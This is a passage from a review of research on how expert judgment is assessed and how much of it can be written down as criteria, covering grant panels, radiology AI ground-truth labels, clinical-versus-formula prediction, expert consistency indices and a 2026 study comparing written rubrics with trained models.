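Academics who award research fellowships have to compare proposals from fields with different ideas of good research. Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009), in *Fairness as Appropriateness*, studied 12 panels in five American competitions for the social sciences and humanities. They conducted 81 interviews, 66 with panelists and the rest with officials and chairs, usually within days or weeks of the decisions. They could observe only three panels.

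The panelists thought a decision was fair when they had judged each proposal by the standards of its own field, rather than applying the same criteria to every proposal. Mallard and colleagues call this practice "cognitive contextualization". If a panel asked both an economist and a literary scholar which hypothesis they would test, it would be treating them identically, but the literary scholar could reasonably complain that the question doesn't suit the work. A funder could partly solve this problem by writing a separate rubric for each discipline, but someone would still have to decide which rubric suits a proposal that falls between disciplines.

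The sociologist Michèle Lamont used the same interviews in her book *How Professors Think* (2009). According to Mesny (2009), in *Book Review/Compte Rendu*, panelists interpreted official criteria such as originality and significance in several ways. They also used unwritten criteria, including elegance, and 41% mentioned moral qualities of the applicant, such as determination or humility. Some of the unwritten criteria were signals of social class. A model trained on the panels' verdicts might learn these signals as readily as originality, so an overseer should not assume that every unwritten standard is worth preserving.

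Mesny objects that Lamont interviewed only two economists, too few to support claims about how economists judge, and trusts the system too much. Nearly all the panelists believed they had picked the best proposals, but this is weak evidence that they had, since the study did not follow up on what the winners and losers went on to produce.

### Radiology tools and their answer keys

Radiologists at a large American hospital had a more direct reason to examine their own judgment, because they had to decide whether to adopt AI tools that imitated it. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed them for 11 months in 2019. The researchers sat in on 31 meetings, conducted 22 interviews and read more than 150 articles about such tools. The 23 managers in the study were medically trained, and most still read scans every day or week.

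The managers evaluated five tools, all of them image classifiers rather than agents, and each did one narrow job. Developers train and test such tools on separate sets of images labelled with the right answer, and they call these labels "ground truth". Before adopting a tool, the managers ran a pilot on the hospital's own images, for which they had to produce their own labels.

| Tool and its job | Developers' labels | Reported score | Labels in the hospital's pilot |
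|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outline three regions of a tumour on an MRI scan | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist then revised | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age: estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand x-ray | Average of three paediatric radiologists' estimates | 0.989 | Average of two radiologists' estimates |
| Chest triage: move urgent chest x-rays up the queue | Diagnoses by four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two radiologists |
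| Mammogram: mark malignant areas | Biopsy results within 120 days | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |
| Breast ultrasound: classify an abnormality that a doctor has marked | Biopsy results, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |

The brain tumour scores measure how much two outlines overlap. The others are AUC ("area under the curve") scores. For a tool that looks for a disease, the AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Cases count as diseased or healthy according to their labels, so if the labels are an expert's opinion, the score measures agreement with that expert.

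Suppose a tool gives the same yes-or-no answer as the label for 95 of 100 scans, and 80 of the labels are correct. The tool is right on 85 scans if its five disagreements all correct wrong labels, but on only 75 if they all contradict correct ones. Its reported agreement would be 95% either way. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10 to 20% of cases, so the 20% error rate assumed here is at the high end.

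The managers at first trusted the scores, and asked about the labellers' experience but not their methods. All five pilots then disappointed them. When they projected the brain tumour tool's outlines on a screen, one manager called the result "atrocious" because it included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

When the managers looked for an explanation, they found that the labels and the tools' inputs left out much of what radiologists rely on. The experts who labelled mammograms had not looked at the patient's earlier images. The developers did this so that people and software would have the same information, but a radiologist who ignored earlier images would be committing malpractice. Such a comparison makes the software look better than it would against radiologists working normally. The ultrasound tool received two cropped images and none of the patient's history.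 Radiologists also phone colleagues about a puzzling case or order another kind of scan, but a label records only the answer.

The managers then examined their own pilot labels and found reasons to doubt them too. They could not agree that one of the brain tumour outlines was right. It followed the hospital's protocol, but the field had several outlining methods that gave different results. A manager in the bone age section admitted, "I have no idea how good we are." Radiologists use different atlases to estimate bone age, and the same radiologist may give a different estimate on another day.

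Even so, the hospital pursued three of the tools further. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that "almost anything would be an improvement", and they hoped the bone age tool would also improve on an uncertain method. They accepted the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read x-rays, so a false alarm would do little harm as long as the tool didn't miss urgent cases. They had also adapted its labels to their purpose by counting an enlarged heart as normal, which changed how many patients went to the front of the queue. The future of the two breast cancer tools remained unclear. Both the tools and the radiologists had made mistakes, and the ultrasound tool took extra time because a doctor had to draw a box around each abnormality.

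Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the scores captured experts' "know-what", meaning their answers, but missed their "know-how", the practices that make uncertain answers good enough to act on. They note that a radiologist sued over a wrong diagnosis can defend it by showing that they followed proper practice. They recommend that human experts keep the final say in areas where knowledge is very uncertain.

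The know-how explanation fits the mammogram labels well, but it doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Telling a scalp from a tumour doesn't take tacit knowledge. The managers noticed that the brain tumour tool's developers had used cleaner, research-grade images, and software often does worse on images unlike those in its training data. The bone age tool may have learned a different standard from the hospital's. Some of the missing know-how was missing data. An agent with access to a patient's records could open the earlier images, and a developer could require labellers to do the same. The hospital did not test whether that would have been enough.

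### What experts leave out of interviews

Expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, apply rules that a programmer has written down, often after interviewing a specialist. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the people who built these systems. In *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (1989), she and Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist who had built some himself, described the pitfalls of trying to obtain experts' know-how through interviews. Some came from how the builders conducted the interviews and others from how they thought about knowledge.

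Forsythe found that builders of expert systems tended to treat knowledge as a set of rules that experts carry in their heads and can state when asked. They often relied on one expert and treated that person's account as representative of the whole field. This left out what experts do without noticing, what they get from colleagues and what varies between workplaces, so the resulting rules could describe the job poorly even when they accurately recorded the interview.

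Researchers at Xerox spent years on an expert system for diagnosing photocopier faults and showed it to technicians in 1991. The technicians thought it ingenious but not much use, because it covered only common faults that they already knew how to fix.

Someone who writes a rubric for an agent by interviewing a senior banker or lawyer runs the same risk. They could reduce it by watching several practitioners review real work and asking about each correction as it happens. Ann, for example, did not think to tell Sue what a change in slope looked like until seeing the tape in the wrong place.

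### Judgments that resist metrics

Five kinds of judgment recur in these studies. They resist metrics to different degrees, and for different reasons.

| Judgment | Evidence | Why a metric tends to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | A technician in Brand's account learned from discarded copies that the customer had reported the wrong fault. | Most metrics take the stated problem as given. |
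| Deciding what is relevant | Sue could not find a "change in slope" until Ann pointed to one (Goodwin). Radiologists use earlier images that labellers never saw (Lebovitz and colleagues). | A rubric can require someone to check earlier images, but recognising what matters in them takes training. |
| Handling exceptions | The manual's instructions for E053 did not cover the dicorotron fault (Brand). | People can write down an exception only after they have met it. |
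| Knowing when enough has been done | Radiologists decide whether to give a diagnosis or order another test, often without ever learning if they were right (Lebovitz and colleagues). | The outcome may take a year to appear, or never become known. |
| Fitting the work to its audience | Panelists changed their standards to suit each discipline (Mallard and colleagues). | The right standard depends on who will use the work, and no list of users stays complete. |

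The evidence for this table comes from a few places, including one field school and one hospital. The observers also had to choose what to record, and others might have drawn up a different list. Goodwin acknowledges that any camera position "constitutes a theory about what is relevant". Mallard and colleagues relied mainly on panelists' accounts of meetings the researchers had not seen, and Orr sympathised with the technicians, whose trade he had once practised.

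The fieldworkers also did not test whether a better metric or manual would have worked. Xerox came closest. In the 1990s its researchers built a database called Eureka, in which technicians recorded the problems they had found, with their causes and solutions. Experienced colleagues checked every tip. In an early trial in France, the researchers compared 40 technicians who had Eureka with 40 similar technicians who did not. After two months, the technicians with Eureka had about 10% lower parts costs and average service times, with no significant difference on Xerox's other measures. The trial was small, and the people who ran it had designed the system, but it suggests that much of what the technicians told each other over breakfast could have been written down.

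Xerox France offered to pay technicians for the tips they added to its Eureka database. The technicians who helped design Eureka turned the money down because they expected it to produce more tips rather than better ones. They asked for their names on the tips instead. The database still left out most of what technicians knew about handling customers. Brand suggests this was because technicians around the world serviced the same machines, but each team had its own customers.

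## Studies of when expert judgment deserves trust

Fieldworkers have seen practitioners notice many things that manuals and labels leave out, but rarely checked how often the practitioners were right. Psychologists have checked, mostly by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. Their results give an overseer good reason to be wary of an expert who claims to "just know".

### Formulas and clinicians

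In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from success at college to violent behaviour. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information that the clinicians had.

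Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians neglect base rates, meaning how common an outcome is overall. Suppose 5 of every 100 patients will become violent, and a warning sign appears in 4 of those 5 but also in 19 of the other 95. A clinician who sees the sign may well predict violence, yet only 4 of the 23 such patients, or 17%, will become violent. A formula fitted to past cases accounts for the base rate automatically.

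William Grove and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Formulas had some of their largest advantages in diagnosing throat infections and predicting college grades, job turnover and suicide attempts. When the two do equally well, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less than a clinician's time.

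The formulas can be simple. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes presents evidence that a weighted sum of the relevant facts predicts an outcome better than clinical intuition does, even if someone picks the weights by feel or makes them all equal. This holds when both the facts and the outcome are numbers.

### A model that outperforms the person it copies

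Statisticians had fitted these formulas to known outcomes, which arguably gave the formulas an unfair advantage. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, removed that advantage by fitting formulas to the experts' own judgments. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on 11 personality test scales.

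Goldberg modeled each psychologist by calculating the 11 weights that best predicted that person's ratings from the test scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then measured how closely the psychologists' ratings and the models' predictions correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
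| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Three scales added together, minus two others | 0.44 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they were built to imitate. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

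A model of an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert because people are inconsistent. A psychologist may weigh the scales in a profile sensibly overall but rate one profile too high when tired and another too low after seeing several severe cases. Because these errors go in both directions, they largely cancel out when someone estimates the psychologist's weights from hundreds of profiles. The model then applies the same weights every time.

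Goldberg used an equation to show when this helps. The model's accuracy is G × Rₑ, where Rₑ is how well the best possible weights predict the diagnosis and G is how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with those weights. The psychologist's own accuracy is

G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

where Rₛ is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow their own weighting. The second term credits any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express, with C measuring how valid it is. On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist scores 0.24 from the first term and about 0.05 from the second. So the psychologists did see something that their models missed, but departing from their own weighting cost them 0.07 and gained them only 0.05.

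The averages in the table support this explanation. Pooling 29 people's ratings also cancels random errors, and Goldberg found no further gain from modelling the pooled ratings.

The models' advantage was small, however, and the diagnoses came from other clinicians. Goldberg marked only three of the seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", which normally means that the people making the diagnosis had not relied on the test under study. The typical model was ahead by 0.02 and 0.10 in two of those groups and behind by 0.07 in the third, which was the largest. Weighting the three groups by size puts the psychologists slightly ahead.

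Other evidence is less open to this objection. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961) in which people learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. The experimenters set the right answers and designed them to depend on how the features combined. One subject's judgments correlated 0.84 with the right answers, while a simple weighted model of that subject reached 0.89. Kahneman and Klein cite a large later review by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) that found strong support for Goldberg's effect.

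Modelling a judge removes random errors but keeps systematic ones. If all 29 psychologists had given too much weight to the same misleading scale, their models would have too, and averaging the ratings would not have corrected the error.

### Verdicts that no outcome can check

All of these studies needed an outcome to score the experts against. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that such a standard seldom exists where experts work, which is why people need experts. If experienced solicitors agree that a letter to a client is callous, their agreement serves as the standard, and a formula that rates the letter as considerate has failed to match it. Meehl's evidence therefore cannot show that formulas would judge such letters better than solicitors do.

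This reply is a stronger defense of the profession's shared standard than of any one member's judgment. A solicitor can misjudge what solicitors in general would think, and may judge the same letter differently at different times. Goldberg's result probably applies here too, so the average of several solicitors' judgments, or a model of one solicitor's judgments, may be closer to the profession's standard than a single solicitor's verdict on a given day.

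The studies also tested only part of the experts' work, which was combining data that had already been collected. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, frame the dispute as one between two ways of combining data. Goldberg's psychologists received 11 numbers that a test had already produced, whereas Orr's photocopier technician had to think of looking in the wastepaper bin. Goldberg thought people should concentrate on finding new clues and leave the combining to formulas, at least where outcomes are known. If even equal weights work well, much of the skill must lie in knowing which information to include.

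### When intuition is trustworthy

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite expectations about expert judgment. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could tell how they would do, but his assessments had almost no predictive value when compared with reports from the training school. The feeling persisted anyway, and he named it the "illusion of validity". Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions without comparing options. They usually considered one plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they foresaw a problem.

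The two spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, intuition is recognition. The situation provides a cue, and the cue calls up something the expert has learned. People can acquire this skill only under two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what the expert is trying to judge.
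2. The expert must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first explain how they knew. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular cases with the nurses. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the cues to create a course for new nurses, so much of what the nurses had seemed unable to explain could be put into words and taught.

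People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true, which presumably made him more confident.

An expert's confidence is poor evidence that their judgment is right. Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, and even weak information can be very consistent.

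The psychologist James Shanteau had already compared occupations in this way. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of work. Researchers who studied decisions had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

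His review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. For example, an auditor may be good at judging money owed by customers but bad at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that such "fractionated" expertise is normal, so one should ask whether a person is skilled at a particular task rather than whether they are an expert.

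The following table applies the two conditions to four judgments. The entry for bankers is an extrapolation, since neither review covered them.

| Judgment | Is the environment regular? | Is the feedback useful? | Trust in an unexplained verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neonatal nurse suspects an infection | Yes, early signs precede the illness | Yes, tests soon confirm or refute the suspicion | High enough to act on at once |
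| A stock analyst expects a share to beat the market | Hardly, because the price already reflects public information | It is plentiful but mostly records luck | Very low |
| An admissions officer expects an applicant to do well | Weakly, since grades and test scores predict only part of later success | It is slow, and nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done | Lower than in a tested formula |
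| An investment banker finds a presentation unfit for a client | Partly, since clients differ | Senior colleagues respond quickly, clients less often | Higher for errors and house style than for what will persuade the client |

The banker may have learned mainly what senior colleagues approve of. That is enough if the bank wants work that meets its own standards, but those colleagues could all be wrong about what helps clients, and the banker would have learned the same mistake from them.

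*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports a consensus that expertise emerges only under identifiable conditions. The evidence for particular professions is weaker. Klein's field mostly identifies experts by asking their colleagues, a less demanding test than Meehl's. There is no right answer to compare a criminal sentence with, so a court judge can't be bad at sentencing in quite the same sense that a stockbroker can be bad at picking shares.

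### Measuring consistency without a right answer

Even without an outcome, an overseer can check whether an expert gives similar verdicts on similar work. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), David Weiss and Shanteau proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index (CWS) for this. A good judge should rate different cases differently and the same case similarly each time, so the index divides the variance between cases by the variance between repeated ratings of the same case.

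Suppose three reviewers each rate three memos twice on a scale from 1 to 10. Their colleagues consider memo A the weakest and memo C the best.

| Reviewer | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Variance between memos | Variance between repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Inconsistent | 1, 4 | 7, 4 | 10, 7 | 18 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Consistent but biased | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

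The consistent reviewer's average ratings are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5. The variance of these averages is (9 + 0 + 9)/2 = 9, which the index doubles to 18 because each average comes from two ratings. Each pair of ratings is one point apart, which gives a variance of 0.5 between repeats, so the index is 18/0.5 = 36. The inconsistent reviewer has the same averages, but each pair of ratings is three points apart, which raises the variance between repeats to 4.5 and lowers the index to 18/4.5 = 4. A reviewer who gave every memo about 5 would also score badly, however steady they were, because their ratings would barely vary between memos.

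The biased reviewer likes long memos, and memo A is the longest. This reviewer ranks the memos in the opposite order from their colleagues and still scores 36. A harsh reviewer who took a point off every rating would also score 36. The index measures how consistently a judge applies a standard, so a judge with a bad standard can still score well.

*Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) tested the CWS index on tasks with a known right answer. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from different distances. The researchers calculated each golfer's CWS from how far the ball travelled, without using the target's position. The golfers' ranking by CWS correlated 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. Ranking the golfers by closeness to the group's average matched accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.89, but that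 method works only when the group is roughly right.

The CWS index gave less encouraging results with pilots. In the first study of *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly. Flying experience may not improve this judgment, or the geography students may have applied a simple idea of bad weather very consistently. CWS scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

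### What to ask of an expert who cannot explain

Suppose a senior banker rejects a fifth of an agent's presentations and says only that they don't work. The bank should first check the banker's record of judging presentations, if there is one, such as whether clients sent back any that the banker had approved. A distinguished career in negotiating deals would be much weaker evidence that the banker judges presentations well.

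The bank should also show the banker some presentations twice, several weeks apart, with the names and colours changed so that the banker doesn't recognise them. If the verdicts often change, the bank needs more reviewers or a model of the banker's past verdicts. A second banker should judge a sample before the two have talked. Professions can also handle inconsistent verdicts with checklists and overall ratings by several examiners.

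Repeated judgments won't reveal a consistent bias, so the bank should also vary details that shouldn't affect the verdict. It could pad a presentation with harmless text, or tell the banker that a colleague made it rather than an agent. A change in the verdict would reveal a bias, but only one somebody had thought to test for. Two bankers may agree because they share a bias, so the bank should sometimes ask the clients as well.

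Most experts have learned their cues from human work. A junior banker who formats every table neatly has often checked the figures too, so neatness may be a valid cue. But an agent can produce neat tables whether or not the figures are right. To relearn which cues to trust, a banker reviewing the agent's work needs the kind of feedback the nurses had. The bank could have someone check a random sample of the agent's presentations, including ones the banker approved, against the source documents and promptly tell the banker what they found.

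## A measurement of how much judgment can be put into words

Goldberg's models imitated psychologists by weighing 11 test scores that someone else had chosen. A language model can instead learn from thousands of pieces of work and the verdicts people gave them. If it then predicts new verdicts better than a written list of criteria does, the difference indicates how much the list leaves out. Spangher and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

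The study used 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments to create 42 prediction tasks. People had made these judgments in the normal course of events, not for an experiment. Some came from gatekeepers, such as conference reviewers accepting a paper, and some from experts who picked a few winners from a large pool, as prize juries do. The rest came from communities, through votes on a story or citations of a paper, for example. Only about 16 million of the judgments are records of individual decisions, and the others are totals, such as the number of likes on a news outlet's tweets.

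### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

For each task, the researchers built three predictors. The simplest used only programs, which might check whether a code change makes failing tests pass, or measure the paragraphing of a story. The second added written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story or "airtight steps, no hidden assumptions" for a proof. A model judge scored every text on each criterion, and a second model learned from past verdicts how much weight to give each score. The most powerful, the *full model*, was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that the researchers trained directly on the texts and verdicts, adding the criterion scores where this helped.

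They measured accuracy by AUC, as the developers of the radiology tools did. AUC here is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen unpreferred one, so guessing gives 0.5. On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people vote on short stories, the programs scored 0.609, the programs plus written criteria scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792.

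The *verifiability gap* is the improvement from adding written criteria to the programs, here 0.056. The *articulability gap* is the further improvement from using the full model, here 0.127. To compare tasks, the researchers calculate an *articulated share*, which counts only the improvement over guessing:

articulated share = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For the stories, the articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or about 57%. Given 1,000 pairs of one popular and one unpopular story, guessing would pick the popular one about 500 times, the written criteria 665 times and the full model 792 times. The criteria account for 165 of the full model's 292 correct picks beyond guessing. The full model gets about 200 pairs wrong, perhaps because some votes reflect luck or personal taste, or because it failed to learn some of the readers' standards. The articulated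 share leaves out those pairs, so it is a share of what the full model can predict, not of everything readers value.

### Missed criteria and misleading cues

A poor list of criteria would make the measured gap too large, so the researchers used four automated methods to search for good criteria. In one, a language model read examples with their verdicts, proposed criteria that might explain the verdicts, and then proposed more after seeing which texts the list got wrong.

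To estimate what the search had missed, they adapted a method for estimating how many species remain unseen. If most of the criteria in the latest round are repeats, few are probably left to find. The estimate of the missing value is

G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the AUC gained by searching and μ is the fraction of the latest proposals that no earlier round had produced. For votes on jokes, the search had raised the AUC by about 0.032, and 40% of the last proposals were new. The missing criteria could then add about 0.032 × 0.4/0.6, or 0.02. The full model was ahead by 0.039, so better criteria might close half the gap but probably not all of it. This assumes that a search tends to find the most useful criteria first. For the stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and a fitted curve levelled off at 0.668. In five other tasks, including citations, the estimate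 exceeded 0.05, and Spangher and colleagues accept that further searching could narrow those gaps.

The gap would also be too large if the full model had picked up cues that have nothing to do with quality. On a question-and-answer site, for example, the first answer may get more votes just because it has been there longest. The researchers listed such cues for each task and then compared texts that shared a cue, deleted giveaways such as signatures, or subtracted the part of a predictor's score that the cues could explain.

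Subtracting 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC on stories from 0.792 to 0.737. That is still well above the AUC of the written criteria, but it would raise the articulated share to about 70%. In ten of the thirteen tasks where the researchers tried this, the full model fell to the level of the written criteria or below. They consider the subtraction too harsh because it also removes real quality that goes along with a cue. For example, a longer story may be better partly because it had room to develop. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how much of the gap in those ten tasks comes from misleading cues.

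Timing makes the results for the stories particularly hard to interpret. When a story was posted and how early it appeared in its thread predicted votes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model achieved from the story's text. Adjusting for timing cut one version of the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. Among stories posted at similar points in their threads, the gap was between 0.057 and 0.089. The written criteria still seem to miss something about the stories, but probably less than the 57% figure suggests.

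### Results by field

Spangher and colleagues report that people can articulate at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These ranges match the averages for each field, but shares vary much more across the 28 individual tasks with a usable full model. A share of 100% means the criteria or programs did at least as well as the full model.

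| Field | Tasks | Average articulated share | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 89% | Code changes that a project accepted, 72% | Competition solutions that used the official approach, 100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 88% | Votes on answers, 74% | Competition solutions that used the official approach, 95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | Public comments that led an agency to change a rule, 85% | Public comments that got a response, 88% |
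| Journalism | 4 | 85% | Engagement with news tweets, 68% | Placement on a homepage, 95% |
| Humour | 5 | 83% | Posts that moderators of five forums removed, 68% | Jokes that moderators removed, 96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 67% | Posts that moderators of four forums removed, 27% | Stories that made an annual "top 50" list, 100% |
| Academia | 3 | 61% | Citations, 58% | Papers that a conference chose to highlight, 64% |

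The lowest figure, 27%, is low largely because the task used a single set of weights for four Reddit forums, including one for horror stories and one for discussing books. When the researchers fitted the weights separately for each forum, the AUC of the written criteria rose from 0.606 to between 0.696 and 0.837, closing most of the gap. The moderators' standards could be put into words, but the importance of each criterion varied by forum. A company that uses one rubric for several departments could mistake such a difference for tacit knowledge. Separate weights did not help in eight other tasks that the researchers divided by subfield, so shared weights don't explain the gaps in general.

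Judgments of humour were easier to put into words than the researchers had expected. On a joke forum, one of the strongest criteria was whether the joke misdirects the reader before the reveal. In a typical humour task, the written criteria captured 85% of the predictable preference, while programs captured about 30%. A rubric for jokes may therefore be worth writing even though a script can't replace it.

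In mathematics, programs that checked answers for correctness barely predicted which one the asker would accept. Their AUC was at most 0.55, compared with 0.63 when combined with written criteria. When two answers are both correct, the asker may accept the one that is easier to follow. The checks may also have been weak, since most answers are informal text and not code for a proof checker. In either case, rewarding an agent only for correct answers would do little to teach it what makes an answer helpful.

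### Who judges, and how many

Across the 28 tasks, the articulability gap tended to be larger when more people contributed to a verdict (rank correlation 0.46). The gap was largest for community votes and smallest for experts' selections. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds and keeps revising.

The correlation only weakly supports that idea. The number of judges mostly reflects the type of decision: one person accepts an answer, about four reviewers score a paper, and a crowd votes on a story. For votes and citations, the number of judges is also part of the outcome, because a story counts as preferred when many people upvote it. Experts who select winners may have smaller gaps because they have to defend their choices, which favours reasons they can state. Their selections were also hard for every predictor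 to anticipate. Nobody has tested whether adding people to a panel makes its verdicts harder to put into words.

### When the predictors choose different texts

An overseer might use such a predictor to choose between several outputs, so it matters whether the full model or the written criteria pick better when they disagree. The test used groups of texts by human writers, such as several stories written for the same prompt. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model picked people's preferred text more often than the written criteria did. When the two picked different texts, people's choice matched the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria's for story votes, and 4.4 times as often for citations.

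They then had three language models write responses under six different instructions, and added responses written by people. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile under the written criteria, while the criteria's top-ranked response was only at about the 60th percentile under the full model. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked highest a scene with plenty of dialogue that scored full marks for escalation and payoff but zero for voice. The full model ranked highest a first-person account that scored zero for escalation and payoff but full marks for voice.

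So choosing texts by the written criteria seems to lose more of what the full model values than choosing by the full model loses of what the criteria value. Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, but nobody asked people which of these texts they preferred, and both predictors could be wrong. We should also expect some asymmetry because the full model can use the same criteria. Choosing from about twenty texts is much weaker optimisation than training an agent on the criteria, and the researchers left such training for later work.

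### What the gap may consist of

The study measured people's preferences, which can differ from how competent the work is. A project's maintainers may reject good code because they have other priorities, and citations reflect attention as well as merit. For citations, the researchers added information about how often similar papers had been cited, but no new criteria, and this closed 46% of the gap. The full model had apparently learned, in part, which topics and approaches were doing well in the field, which a researcher could look up without any special sense of quality.

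Some of what the full model learned also went out of date. A full model trained on press releases up to 2021 had an AUC 0.066 lower on releases from the next two years than one trained on all years. It also did worse than the written criteria. For conference acceptances, the difference in AUC was only 0.011. An overseer who trains a model on past verdicts therefore needs to keep checking it against new ones.

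All the predictors worked from text, which leaves out much of what people judge. The researchers tried to predict which *Saturday Night Live* sketches the programme would cut after dress rehearsal, using transcripts of 36 sketches that aired and 36 that did not. None did clearly better than guessing, perhaps because the decision depended on performance and running time. The texts also contain little evidence of how they were produced, so a study of this kind would probably miss a shortcut like the one in the fruit fly case.

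One test measured how much of a story's appeal survives in a description. A language model described each story in 60 words without access to its votes or the criteria. With all the training data, a model trained on these descriptions reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the stories themselves. The descriptions therefore kept about 77% of the stories' advantage over the written criteria. In a smaller test, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference. People seem able to state most of the features that make a given story popular, but they find it hard to write general criteria that pick out those features in advance.

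A better judge or better criteria might narrow the gap further. The researchers estimated that an ideal model judge would add at most 0.031 to the AUC, and that rewriting the criteria to suit each judge would add up to 0.05 in peer review. But they tested open models of modest size, so a much stronger judge could add more than 0.031. The study also had no expert-written rubric. For citations, the judge scored 0.835 when asked to predict the outcome without any criteria, and 0.868 when this prediction was combined with the criteria, which is close to the full model's 0.884. The researchers don't count this as articulation, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't include a standard, and the judge may have memorized well-known papers in training.

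The full model could improve too, which would widen the gap. Its accuracy on stories was still rising as the researchers gave it more examples. They decline to call the gap tacit knowledge because they identified it only by ruling out other explanations. Two people who read texts with large gaps often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but struggled to describe them further.

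### Extracting expertise from behaviour

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) also tried to turn records of expert work into written guidance. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, they gave GPT-4o a set of 320 short maths-tutoring conversations, each ending with a child's mistake and two replies, one by a novice tutor and one by an expert. They had the model infer and write out the steps the experts followed, then compared these with a three-step framework that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

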